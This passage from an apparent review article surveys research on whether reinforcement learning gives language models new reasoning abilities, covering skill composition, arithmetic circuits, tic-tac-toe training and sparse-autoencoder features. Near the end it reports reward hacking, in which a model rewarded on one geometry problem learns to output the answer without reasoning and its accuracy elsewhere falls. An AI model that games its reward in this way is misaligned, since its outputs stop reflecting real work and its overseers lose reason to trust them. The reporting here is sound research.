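In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring characters, and func_15 puts « and » around each character. The model has to apply the functions in the right order. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives «a»«b», but the opposite order gives «a»«a»«b», because the brackets separate the two a's before func_16 can remove one.

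Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct until it could apply each function from its name alone. They then used RL with an outcome reward and tested the model on combinations of functions that had not appeared in RL. After RL on single functions, the model scored below 25% on pairs and close to zero on longer combinations. After RL on pairs, it scored 64% on pairs, and its accuracy rose from about 5% to 27% on combinations of three functions and from about 1% to 15% on combinations of four. Rejection fine-tuning on pairs scored only 15% on pairs and at most 2.6% on combinations of three.

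The pass@k results help explain why Yue and colleagues found no new abilities. On problems with one or two functions, the base model caught up with the RL model as the number of attempts grew. On problems with five functions, the RL model's lead grew from about 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that RL is unlikely to build anything new on problems that the base model can already solve.

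The model's mistakes changed too. Before RL on pairs, it mostly failed by ignoring that the functions were nested or by misunderstanding their order. Afterwards, it never ignored the nesting, and most of its failures were mistakes in applying a single function.

Some of the improvement carried over to Countdown, the number puzzle that Park and colleagues used. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basics of Countdown but gave it RL only on string functions. Its accuracy on three-number puzzles rose from about 17% to 35% after RL that included pairs of functions, but only to about 20% after RL on single functions. Without the basic Countdown training, RL on string functions didn't help. The skill that transferred may be a general habit of using intermediate results, since Countdown doesn't involve nested functions.

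Still, the ability to combine functions was probably not entirely new, since the model could already solve many pairs before RL if given enough attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues also point out that a large pre-trained model may already have learned to combine functions, which would make it hard to tell whether RL built the ability or amplified it.

### Why known parts sometimes fail to combine

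In two other experiments, knowing the parts wasn't enough. Krishnamurthy and colleagues chained several of their modulo 11 arithmetic problems together, so that the answer to one fed into the next, and used RL to train a small Qwen model on chains of three to five problems. RL brought large gains if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two problems, but none if it had included only separate problems, even though the model could solve those. They note that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

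In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Qu fine-tuned three small models on different examples and then trained them with RL on problems that mixed the two operations in sequences of two to four steps. The table shows average accuracy on new mixed problems before and after RL.

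| Fine-tuning before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 mixed examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, plus 300 mixed examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |
| F only, plus 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |

In the first row, all three models could carry out F and G almost perfectly, but only Gemma learned to combine them. RL may not have created this ability from nothing, because Qu found that Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems before RL, each at least once in 64 attempts. Gemma had also failed all 64 attempts at each of 150 test problems before RL, but this could have been chance. If it solved each of the six training problems only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate,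 a test with 9,600 attempts would show no successes about 64% of the time.

Qu's explanation is that RL needs some complete solutions to reinforce, however rare. This could also explain why Krishnamurthy and colleagues' results differ from those of Yuan and colleagues, since the two experiments differ in several ways that affect how often a model succeeds by chance. Yuan and colleagues used a model about five times larger, fine-tuned it on its own reasoning and included the shortest possible combinations in RL. Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned a small model for 20 passes over solutions in a fixed format and began RL with combinations of at least three parts. Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. Including short problems is not enough on its own, since two of Qu's three models failed even though training included sequences of two operations.

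*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which RL did teach a model to combine skills without examples that mixed them. The researchers invented biographies and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer questions either from facts it had memorized or from facts in the prompt. The test questions required both kinds of facts. For instance, the prompt might name a newspaper's new editor, and the model would have to recall who that editor's business partner is and what the partner does.

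Before RL, the model answered 24% to 35% of the mixed questions correctly, and RL nearly doubled its accuracy. The model trained with RL still did better than the model before RL even at 512 attempts. RL helped much less when the model had learned only one of the two skills beforehand. It also helped very little when the model had instead learned from a small set of mixed questions, even though its accuracy before RL was similar. A model's initial success rate therefore doesn't fully predict how much RL will help.

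Cheng and colleagues conclude that RL combines skills only if the base model has mastered each one separately. Each skill in their experiment already involved chaining two to five facts, so the only new part of the combined task was switching between facts in memory and facts in the prompt.

The models in the last row of Qu's table complicate that conclusion. They had never practised G by itself and got at most 1% of isolated G problems right, but RL still improved their accuracy on mixed problems by 17 to 39 percentage points. They could evidently use G within a sequence even though they almost always failed at it on its own. Testing skills separately can therefore underestimate the skills that RL can build on.

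### Starting from no observed successes

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied problems that a base model never solved in testing. Its benchmark, DELTA, includes programming puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. A program can remove colours from the front of the tape, add colours to the end and send the robot along different paths. Sun and colleagues invented a new language for these programs, so models could not have seen solutions in pre-training.

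One family of puzzles asks for a program that accepts only tapes containing a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RL didn't help because it rewarded only programs that passed every test, so there was nothing to reinforce.

Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test passed. This improved the programs for about 100 updates but produced almost no complete solutions. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more updates and then suddenly rose to nearly 100%. The final model solved every puzzle in the test set.

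The model may have been learning during the long wait. Each update used 768 attempts, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would have given RL a complete solution to reinforce about every 13 updates. Partial credit probably made complete solutions just common enough for the ordinary reward to reinforce. The experiment therefore shows that training can take a model from no observed successes to near-perfect accuracy, but it doesn't show that a pass-or-fail reward alone can do so.

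Partial credit doesn't always work. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, it slightly raised the share of tests passed, but the model never produced a complete solution. Training on easier puzzles can replace partial credit, but only if the puzzles are the right kind. Of two equally difficult kinds, puzzles about matching patterns prepared the model for the harder family, and puzzles about comparing numbers did not.

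### How far new procedures reach

Even when RL builds a new procedure, that procedure may not be general. Yuan and colleagues' model solved 64% of problems with two functions, which implies 80% accuracy per function if errors are independent. At that rate, it should have solved 51% of problems with three functions and 41% with four, but it solved only 27% and about 15%. The model could solve some problems with more than two functions, but its accuracy fell faster than compounding errors alone can explain.

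Sun and colleagues found similar limits when they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons. A program passed only if it gave the ball's correct position in every test. Training covered the easiest versions of six kinds of problem, such as those with a rotating container or several balls. After RL, the model solved 70% to 85% of new problems at the training difficulty, 50% to 75% one level up, 15% to 50% two levels up and less than 10% at the hardest level.

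The model combined skills surprisingly well. On problems that combined two kinds of difficulty, such as a moving container and gravity, its success rate rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining skills is easier in programming because a model can join pieces of code without inventing a new strategy.

The model still failed nearly all problems with special starting conditions, such as those that make a ball bounce straight up and down forever. A correct general simulator should handle these cases unless small rounding errors spoil the result. The failures suggest that the model had learned to write simulators that work for typical motion but don't follow the laws of motion in every case.

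## How do language models do arithmetic, and does reward change it?

The best-known evidence on how language models do arithmetic comes from base models, which have not been trained with RL, and covers only answers that a model gives immediately, in one forward pass. These studies can show which mechanisms a model has before RL, but not how RL uses or changes them.

### Many weak rules, one answer

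Nikankin and colleagues, who found the neuron for answers between 150 and 180, studied four base models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their main example is "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158. To find which parts of the network matter for arithmetic, they replaced each part's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as 21 + 17.

In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads, which move information between tokens, copy the two numbers and the operator to the equals sign. The feed-forward layers in the second half of the network, which process each token separately, then raise the score of the right answer. Researchers call such a set of parts a circuit. When Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activity, the circuit preserved 96% of the model's performance, averaged over the four basic operations. (Performance here means the score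 of the right answer relative to the highest-scoring token, on problems the model already got right.)

About 200 neurons in each of those feed-forward layers, or 1.5%, were enough for each operation. An automatic procedure matched 91% of them to at least one kind of heuristic, such as a range, a remainder or a digit pattern in the inputs or the result. Many of these neurons slightly raise the scores of answers that fit their rule. The table shows how such rules can combine for 226 − 68. The first rule comes from a real neuron, and the other two are made up for illustration.

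| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Between 140 and 165 | Ends in 8 | Rules that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| 157 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| 158 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 168 | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |

None of the rules picks out 158 by itself, but 158 is the only answer that fits all three.

To check that the model relies on these neurons, Nikankin and colleagues switched off every neuron of one heuristic type and tested problems to which that type applied. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it generally fell less on problems to which the type didn't apply. The model still solved most problems, partly because other heuristics still contributed to the right answer. Switching off neurons from several relevant types at once lowered accuracy far more. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 well-chosen neurons per layer brought accuracy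 close to zero.

Llama3-8B had more relevant neurons, on average, for 50 problems it got wrong than for 50 it got right, so its mistakes didn't come from a shortage of rules. But on the problems it got wrong, those neurons raised the score of the right answer slightly less.

The study has two main limits. Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories themselves, so a neuron that fits the label "ends in 8" could be part of something more systematic. Also, every number in the study was a single token, which in Llama3-8B means a number no greater than 1,000, so the model had to produce the whole answer at once instead of digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues say that models with a separate token for each digit might give different results. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) supports that caution. In models trained from scratch on addition, the way the tokenizer split numbers determined whether the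 models represented them as repeating waves. When the whole answer was one token, several strategies were possible, and the training algorithm affected the result.

Single-token answers also can't show that a model has a general algorithm, since a finite set of rules could cover all 500,500 additions of whole numbers with a sum below 1,000.

### Addition as rotation

Researchers had already found a much tidier method in small networks trained only on modular addition, in which counting starts again at zero after a fixed number, as on a clock. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes how one such network at first seemed only to memorize its training examples, then replaced the memorized answers with a compact circuit. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the method in 2023, and *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) describes it as turning addition into rotation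 around a circle. On a dial with 12 positions, for example, starting at 9 and moving forward 5 places lands on 2.

The same rotation rule works for every pair of numbers, so it is an exact algorithm for the task. But a modulus of 100 gives only 10,000 possible problems, and there is no reason to expect a network trained on one modulus to work for another.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the same method in three language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The models represent each number using a straight line and four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The representation of a number *a* combines *a* itself with the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/*T* for each period *T*.

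Each circle works like a dial. On the dial with period 10, 36 is at position 6 and 59 is at position 9, so their sum is at position 5, the last digit of 95. The dial with period 100 gives 95 directly, but its neighbouring positions are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the dial with period 10, neighbours are 36 degrees apart, so it takes a much larger error to change the last digit. The straight line helps to distinguish 95 from 195, which share a position on all four dials. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles because adding along the line alone would be less accurate.

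Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the line-and-circles representation by giving it a problem with the wrong first number and then inserting the representation of the right one. This had about 86% of the effect of inserting the model's own activity for the right number. The figure was only 66% for multiplying by 1.5, so the representation leaves out more of what the model uses for that operation.

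In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers together, layers 14 to 18 build the representation of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that combines the two angles, but they suspect it uses identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. They also say rotation may be only one of several methods the models use, especially in Llama3.1-8B, where the evidence for it was weaker.

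### Separate digits and missing carries

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku also seems to combine approximate and exact information. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's 2025 finding that one pathway in the model estimates the size of the result while another works out its last digit. For 36 + 59, the approximate pathway puts the sum near 92 and the exact pathway combines 6 and 9 to get a final 5, which together point to 95.

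When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the activity that represented the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right first digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the final 9 didn't produce the same pattern. The model answered 91, but 6 + 6 ends in 2. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which doesn't match its computation.

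Baeumel and colleagues found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that store a three-digit number as one token. In one example, they ran Llama 3 8B on 347 + 231, which is 578, and replaced the activity of its units neurons with their activity on 261 + 512, which is 773. The model answered 573, so only the last digit changed. The table shows how often, over 200 pairs of additions, such a swap changed the answer exactly as intended.

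| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The method often failed, even though Baeumel and colleagues report results for each group at the selection threshold that worked best. The groups were also large, covering an average of about 60% of the neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B, far more than the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. The two figures measure different things, since a neuron can respond to a digit without having much effect on the answer.

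A bigger gap is that none of these additions required a carry, whereas two random last digits produce one 45% of the time. In a follow-up test, Baeumel and colleagues gave the model 347 + 231 and inserted the units-digit activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. This mostly raised the probability of 572, which has the new last digit but no carry. It had much less effect on 582, which includes the carry, so some other part of the network must handle carries.

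How well a model anticipates carries may limit what it can add. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, conclude that language models look only one digit ahead. Suppose a model is about to write the first digit of 147 + 255. The hundreds add up to 3 and the tens add up to 9, so the first digit is 3 unless the units produce a carry. The units do produce one, making the answer 402, but a model that looks only as far as the tens can't detect this carry. Looking one digit ahead leaves the first digit uncertain 10% of the time for two random numbers, and 20% of the time for three, because the carry can then be as large as 2. This fits their finding that the heuristic works fairly well for two numbers but fails for more.

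*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found an explicit representation of carries in a small model trained on multiplication, in a format that puts a space before each digit of the answer. The paper suggests that large pre-trained models lack a systematic carry because their training data never required one. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) instead proposes that a language model represents the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it, so noise can make it round to the wrong value. If so, some errors come from executing a sound method imprecisely rather than from a missing rule.

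### One mechanism at different levels?

The heuristic, rotation and digit accounts may describe much of the same machinery. A neuron that responds only near position 8 on the dial with period 10 would look, in a plot of its responses, like a rule for answers that end in 8. A neuron that responds to the dial with period 100 would look like a rule for a range of answers. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted combinations of a straight line and waves with the four periods, the model kept about 75% of its performance.

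Baeumel and colleagues similarly suggest that neurons that look like isolated heuristics also help compute individual digits. In a small sample, they found a neuron for results between 900 and 999 in the hundreds group and a neuron for even results in the units group.

The ablation results of Nikankin and colleagues are consistent with either a single algorithm or a set of unrelated rules. If each neuron covers one section of a dial, switching off the neurons for that section would mainly affect sums that land there. Removing a set of unrelated rules would have the same effect. The commenter on the OthelloGPT post raised this problem, that an algorithm running in parallel can look like a list of separate rules.

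Researchers still disagree about how these models do arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues argue that wave-like features are only part of a more complex mechanism, and the weaker results for multiplication support this view. The models that they and Kantamneni and Tegmark studied don't add perfectly. On sums of two numbers below 100, GPT-J scored 80.5%, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98%. GPT-J also represents numbers of 100 or more differently from smaller ones, which is unexpected for a method that should treat numbers of every size alike.

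Other evidence suggests that a model can reuse one addition mechanism widely. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about hours, days and months. To find the month six months after August, the model appears to add 8 and 6 in ordinary base 10 to get 14, then convert that to 2, or February, rather than use a separate calendar rule or add directly on a 12-position dial. The study isolated 28 neurons involved in the addition step. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* argues that such a circuit gives reason to trust the model on unseen additions, as long as the circuit still determines the answer.

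But a model that reuses a mechanism doesn't necessarily apply it consistently. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-8B on three-number problems without letting it write out its steps. It correctly answered 93% of problems of the form A + B − C but only 30% of the form A − B + C, which requires the same two operations in a different order. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 96% and 98%, respectively.

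Mamidanna and colleagues also found that Llama-3-8B can solve A + B + C without adding A and B before it reaches C. They blocked the exchange of information between tokens in roughly the first half of the network, then allowed the last token to receive information from the others for just two layers. This simplified network kept 99.5% of the model's correct answers. The model can evidently do all the problem-specific computation at the last token.

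### Digits, words and code

Most of these studies use bare equations, but models also have to do addition in word problems and code. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether a model uses the same neurons for all three. They wrote each problem as an equation, a short story and Python code, then found the most important neurons for each format separately in three Llama 3 base models.

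Naganna and colleagues found the most overlap between formats when they kept only the 50 to 100 most important neurons per layer. Less important neurons were more specific to one format. In Llama-3-8B, the shared neurons in the later layers were enough for nearly full performance on addition and subtraction once the selection reached 100 to 500 neurons per layer, as long as the attention heads and earlier layers stayed intact.

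Naganna and colleagues then looked at problems that the model solved when they were written as code or a story but got wrong when they were written as equations. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the failures, while copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. For multiplication, it corrected 80% to 85%.

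They conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. The result supports a shared final stage, but it is weaker evidence about the calculation itself. The copied activity comes from neurons in the layers where the answer forms, so it may already contain the answer. Inserting it could correct the output even if the error occurred much earlier, such as when the model processed the numbers.

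The shared neurons also don't play exactly the same role in every format. Only 30.6% of those in Llama-3-8B had identical heuristic labels in all three formats, ranging from 20% for multiplication to 54% for addition. But between any two formats, an average of 75% of a neuron's combined labels appeared in both. For instance, a neuron might respond to both a range and a remainder in one format but only to the range in another.

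### What reward changed in one small model

RL could give a model a general method without changing any of this. As with the written parity tally, a model could add numbers of any length by writing out its work column by column, if it handled each column reliably. Each column has only 200 possible cases, since it involves two digits and a possible carry. RL could teach the model to write out the columns, make each step more reliable, or both.

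Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for internal changes in OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, during RL with an outcome reward. They examined 13 checkpoints, or versions of the model saved during training, using GSM8K problems for which the model wrote out its working. Its first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% at the first checkpoint to 61.3% at the last.

Bangera and Gupta tested whether the model had become better at representing arithmetic mistakes. They took correct solutions, inserted an error into an early step by adding 3 to a number, changing an operation or rescaling a result, and let the model continue. They then trained probes to tell from the network's activity at a later step whether the solution contained an error. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a faulty solution above a correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

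For the errors that added 3, the score stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, a variation smaller than the margin of error of about ±0.044. Scores for the other two kinds of error were similarly flat. Another probe, used to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones, scored 0.93 on the activity at the final answer but was close to chance at the intermediate steps.

Bangera and Gupta conclude that RL changed what the model tends to output but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors. This fits the view that RL mainly amplifies what a model can already do. An earlier comparison using sparse autoencoders (tools that split a network's activity into separate features) also supported that view. But the null result is limited in scope, for several reasons.

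The improvement was so small that its internal cause might be hard to detect. If each problem takes five steps and errors are independent, raising the accuracy of each step from 89.7% to 90.7% would raise overall accuracy from 58.0% to 61.3%. Nobody knows how much a one-point improvement per step should change the probe's score, but the change could easily be smaller than the margin of error.

The first checkpoint also comes from update 200 of RL. If RL changed the representation only before then, the study would have missed the change. The model had been instruction-trained before RL, so even a checkpoint from update 0 would not strictly have been a base model.

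The probes also can't show how the model adds or whether it uses the information about errors. RL could make the heuristic neurons more accurate, or lead the model to correct its mistakes more often, without making the mistakes easier for a probe to detect. The change at the final answer might reflect better answers, but a change in confidence or wording could also let a probe tell the checkpoints apart.

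Bangera and Gupta also report that pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, and they take the high starting figure as proof that the model already had the knowledge. The test had 128 problems, so the increase amounts to three. The model could reach nearly all the right answers before the later updates, but it may not have reached them by sound reasoning, and 2,400 updates of RL may still have added something.

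The study is therefore evidence only that one small model improved slightly without a detectable change in how it represents three kinds of arithmetic error. The Qwen model that Zhao and colleagues trained to multiply improved more, so it would give a better test. Comparing its heuristic neurons and digit circuits before and after RL could show whether the reward improved the arithmetic in each forward pass or only the way the model writes out and checks its working.

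## What do researchers find inside networks trained by reward?

Bangera and Gupta found that a small language model represented arithmetic errors in much the same way throughout RL. Other researchers have looked more broadly at what a reward changes, either by comparing language models before and after RL or by working out how a game-playing network chooses its moves. Language models are harder to interpret because pre-training on text has already given them many skills, whereas the abilities of a network that learns a game from scratch can come only from its reward and its architecture.

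### Splitting activity into features

At each token, every layer of a network produces a list of numbers, with 1,536 entries in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A single entry rarely has a clear meaning, because each one contributes to many patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts this list into a new one, often much longer, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then rebuilds the original list from the new one. Each entry in the new list is called a feature. To interpret a feature, researchers read the passages on which it is most active. One feature might be active mainly on phrases that introduce an equation.

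Features are easier to interpret than raw activity, but an active feature may have no effect on the model's output. The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the text and the version of the network it was trained on, which complicates comparisons between a model before and after RL.

### Learning tic-tac-toe

Nagar and Tan (2026) chose tic-tac-toe for *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* because a program can work out the best moves in all 5,478 legal positions. They used GRPO to train three small models, which read a description of a position, reasoned in writing and gave a move. The reward gave equal weight to making a legal move, making a best move and following the required format. The table shows how often each model chose a best move. The models had to use the same format before RL, so learning it can't explain the gains.

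| Model | Before RL | After RL | After RL, board drawn in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.0% | 75.6% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.4% | 42.1% | 37.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.0% | 27.3% | 22.6% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, Nagar and Tan give the largest model's fall on drawn boards as 73% to 44%.)

Much of the improvement came from learning to name legal moves. Before RL, the largest model named a legal move only 12% of the time. Picking legal moves at random would give a best move 39% of the time in positions with five or more legal moves, and 76% of the time in positions with one or two. The two smaller models therefore show little sign of skill. The largest model did learn to choose between legal moves, since it found a best move 64% of the time in positions with five or more.

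Nagar and Tan also ran a second version of the experiment, in which training left out the test positions and all their rotations and reflections. The model scored 72% on those positions and 73% on the training ones, so it had not just memorized a table of positions and moves. In complete games, it never forfeited by making an illegal move, and 77% of its moves were best moves. It drew all 16 games against one commercial model but lost 84 games to stronger ones.

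A general algorithm for tic-tac-toe would try every continuation and never lose. The trained model doesn't do this reliably. Nagar and Tan also point to its accuracy on boards drawn in text characters, but that result is harder to interpret. After training to make legal moves, the model named a legal move every time when the position was described in words, but only 66% of the time when it was drawn. Many of its failures on drawn boards may therefore come from misreading which squares are free rather than from how it chooses a move.

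Another test used pairs of positions that are rotations or mirror images of each other. The model chose matching moves on about 57% of the pairs, whether or not it had trained on positions of that kind. Some mismatches are harmless because a position can have several best moves. But when Nagar and Tan kept only positions with a single best move, where a perfect player would always match, the figure rose to only 60–63%.

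This shows that the model treats equivalent positions inconsistently, but it doesn't rule out some use of symmetry. The model was right on about 62% of positions with a single best move. If its mistakes on the two positions in a pair were independent, it would get both right 38% of the time, and its moves would match only slightly more often than that. The actual match rate was higher, which could mean that the model partly recognizes equivalent positions, or only that some positions are easy in every orientation.

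### Before the model starts to write

Nagar and Tan then examined the largest model's activity at the end of the prompt. They used a sparse autoencoder to make a two-dimensional map of the positions and measured how strongly various properties separated them along its main axis. During RL, the strongest property changed from whose turn it was to how far the game had progressed. Strategic properties, such as whether a player must block a threat, separated the positions only weakly throughout.

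Probes on the raw activity showed that this change affected the information's prominence, not its content. The probes could perfectly read whose turn it was and the stage of the game both before and after RL. For the strategic situation, the probe scored 0.686 before and 0.684 after, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nagar and Tan conclude that the model learned to rely more on information already explicit in the prompt, without developing higher-level concepts.

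That conclusion goes further than the measurements support, because Nagar and Tan took them before the model had written any reasoning. A model that works out threats in writing does not need to represent them in advance. Nagar and Tan acknowledge that their method would miss any computation during the written reasoning.

The written reasoning does sometimes contain plans, but the examples don't suggest careful search. In one position, O is to move:

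| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | O | O | X |
| Middle | X | X | |
| Bottom | | O | X |

The model wrote that O should take the right-hand square in the middle row to force a win. O can't win here, because X threatens to complete a line on each of the two empty squares and O can block only one. Nagar and Tan note that the move was still a best move, even though the model misdescribed the board. Both legal moves lose equally fast, so both count as best moves and would have earned the same reward. An outcome reward can therefore reinforce a wrong plan.

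Nagar and Tan also tried to find where in the network the model selects its move. They took 100 pairs of nearly identical positions with different best moves, ran the model on one position, and replaced its activity at the point where it gives its answer with its activity from the other position. At layer 25 of 28, the model then played the other position's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without the replacement. The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. This is good evidence that information about the move reaches the point where the model answers late in the network, but it reveals less about how the model computes the move. The model found the right move in 72 of the pairs without the replacement, so 66 is close to what copying a finished answer would produce.

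### Features that appear during RL

Nagar and Tan found no new information inside their models, but *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 features that emerged during RL. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on competition-style mathematics problems and examined 29 checkpoints. They scored each feature by how active it was on words associated with reasoning compared with other words. The scores of the 13 features began near zero and rose steadily. The researchers take this as evidence that RL creates new reasoning behaviours as well as strengthening old ones.

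The paper describes four of these features. One responds to the start of a structured solution, such as an instruction to identify a condition. Another responds to "we can write" before a new equation, and a third responds to words for taking action, such as "test" and "using". The fourth responds to the stock phrase that introduces the final answer. All four could help a model organize its work, but they could also reflect a change in writing style. A model that learns to end every solution with the same phrase would probably develop a feature for it, whether or not the model got better at math.

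The choice of autoencoder also favours the conclusion. The researchers trained it only on the final checkpoint and then applied it to the earlier ones, so it learned patterns useful for describing the model at the end of RL. Some of these patterns would naturally be weak at the start, and an autoencoder trained on the starting model might describe the same ability with different features. The researchers also did not switch off the 13 features to see whether the model's accuracy depended on them.

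Other results in the paper show that a model can gain new features without gaining new ability. The researchers trained separate copies of the model on easy, medium and hard problems, rating difficulty by how many of eight attempts the starting model got right. They then counted the features that emerged at only one difficulty level.

| Training problems | Features that emerged only here | Average score on five benchmarks |
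|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 33.6% |
| Medium | 4 | 38.1% |
| Hard | 35 | 31.9% |

Training on hard problems produced by far the most new features but barely improved on the starting model's average of 30.9%. Several of the features this training strengthened responded to superficial patterns, such as the letters that label points in geometry.

One hard geometry problem, whose answer was 40, shows how this can happen. The model could earn the reward by writing that number without any working. When the researchers trained a copy of the model on this problem alone, its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46 over 58 updates, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65% to 48%. The reward had reinforced answering without reasoning, which the model then did on problems where it didn't work.

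### Existing skills and when to use them

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, argue that RL mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. To test this, they tried to reproduce the effects of RL without changing the base model's weights.

They first trained small sparse autoencoders on sentences from reasoning models. These sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of behaviour per model, such as checking an intermediate result or setting a subgoal. For each behaviour, they found a steering vector, a list of numbers that produces the behaviour when added to the base model's activity.

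Finally, they combined the two models into a hybrid in which the base model writes the solution while the reasoning model processes the same text. When the two would choose different next tokens, the autoencoder identifies which behaviour the reasoning model's activity corresponds to, and the hybrid adds that behaviour's vector to the base model's activity. If the base model already has the necessary skills, this occasional steering should recover much of the reasoning model's advantage.

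Four of the reasoning models came from the Open-Reasoner-Zero project, whose reward checks only the answer. For these models, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the improvement over the base model while steering only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For models that had learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions, the reported average was 11%, but that figure seems to include a model that also had RL. The four models trained only by imitation average about 8%. The clearest comparison is between three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B, and the table shows how much of each one's improvement the hybrid recovered.

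| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then RL | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

On GSM8K, steering raised the base model's accuracy from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the RL model's 97.2%. When Venhoff and colleagues instead picked behaviours at random for two of the RL models, the hybrids recovered only 20% to 28% of the improvement, and random vectors made the base model worse.

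These results support the view that RL relies heavily on what the base model can already do. However, the hybrid also depends heavily on the RL model, which it runs in full at every token so it can detect when the base model is about to diverge from it. Venhoff and colleagues also trained the steering vectors to make the base model's next token match the RL model's. A handful of vectors can't store the answers to hundreds of problems, but the hybrid's success doesn't show that the base model could have learned the right timing from a simple rule.

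For the two largest RL models, the hybrids also recovered only about half of the improvement on the harder benchmarks. New procedures could account for some of the remaining improvement. The behaviour categories are too broad to show whether they do, since a category such as "checking a result" covers many different methods. The logic-circuit macros that Abdulsalam and colleagues found, for example, might not show up as a new kind of behaviour.

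Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) survey research on the internals of reasoning models in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*. They largely agree with Venhoff and colleagues, but allow for exceptions like those of Yuan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, in which RL combined skills that the model had learned separately. They also describe evidence that reasoning models use about as many layers as their base models. If so, RL improves results mainly by having the model write more, not by getting more computation out of each forward pass. Any general algorithm that RL adds would then be more likely to appear in the written steps than in a single pass.

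### Recalling answers instead of working them out

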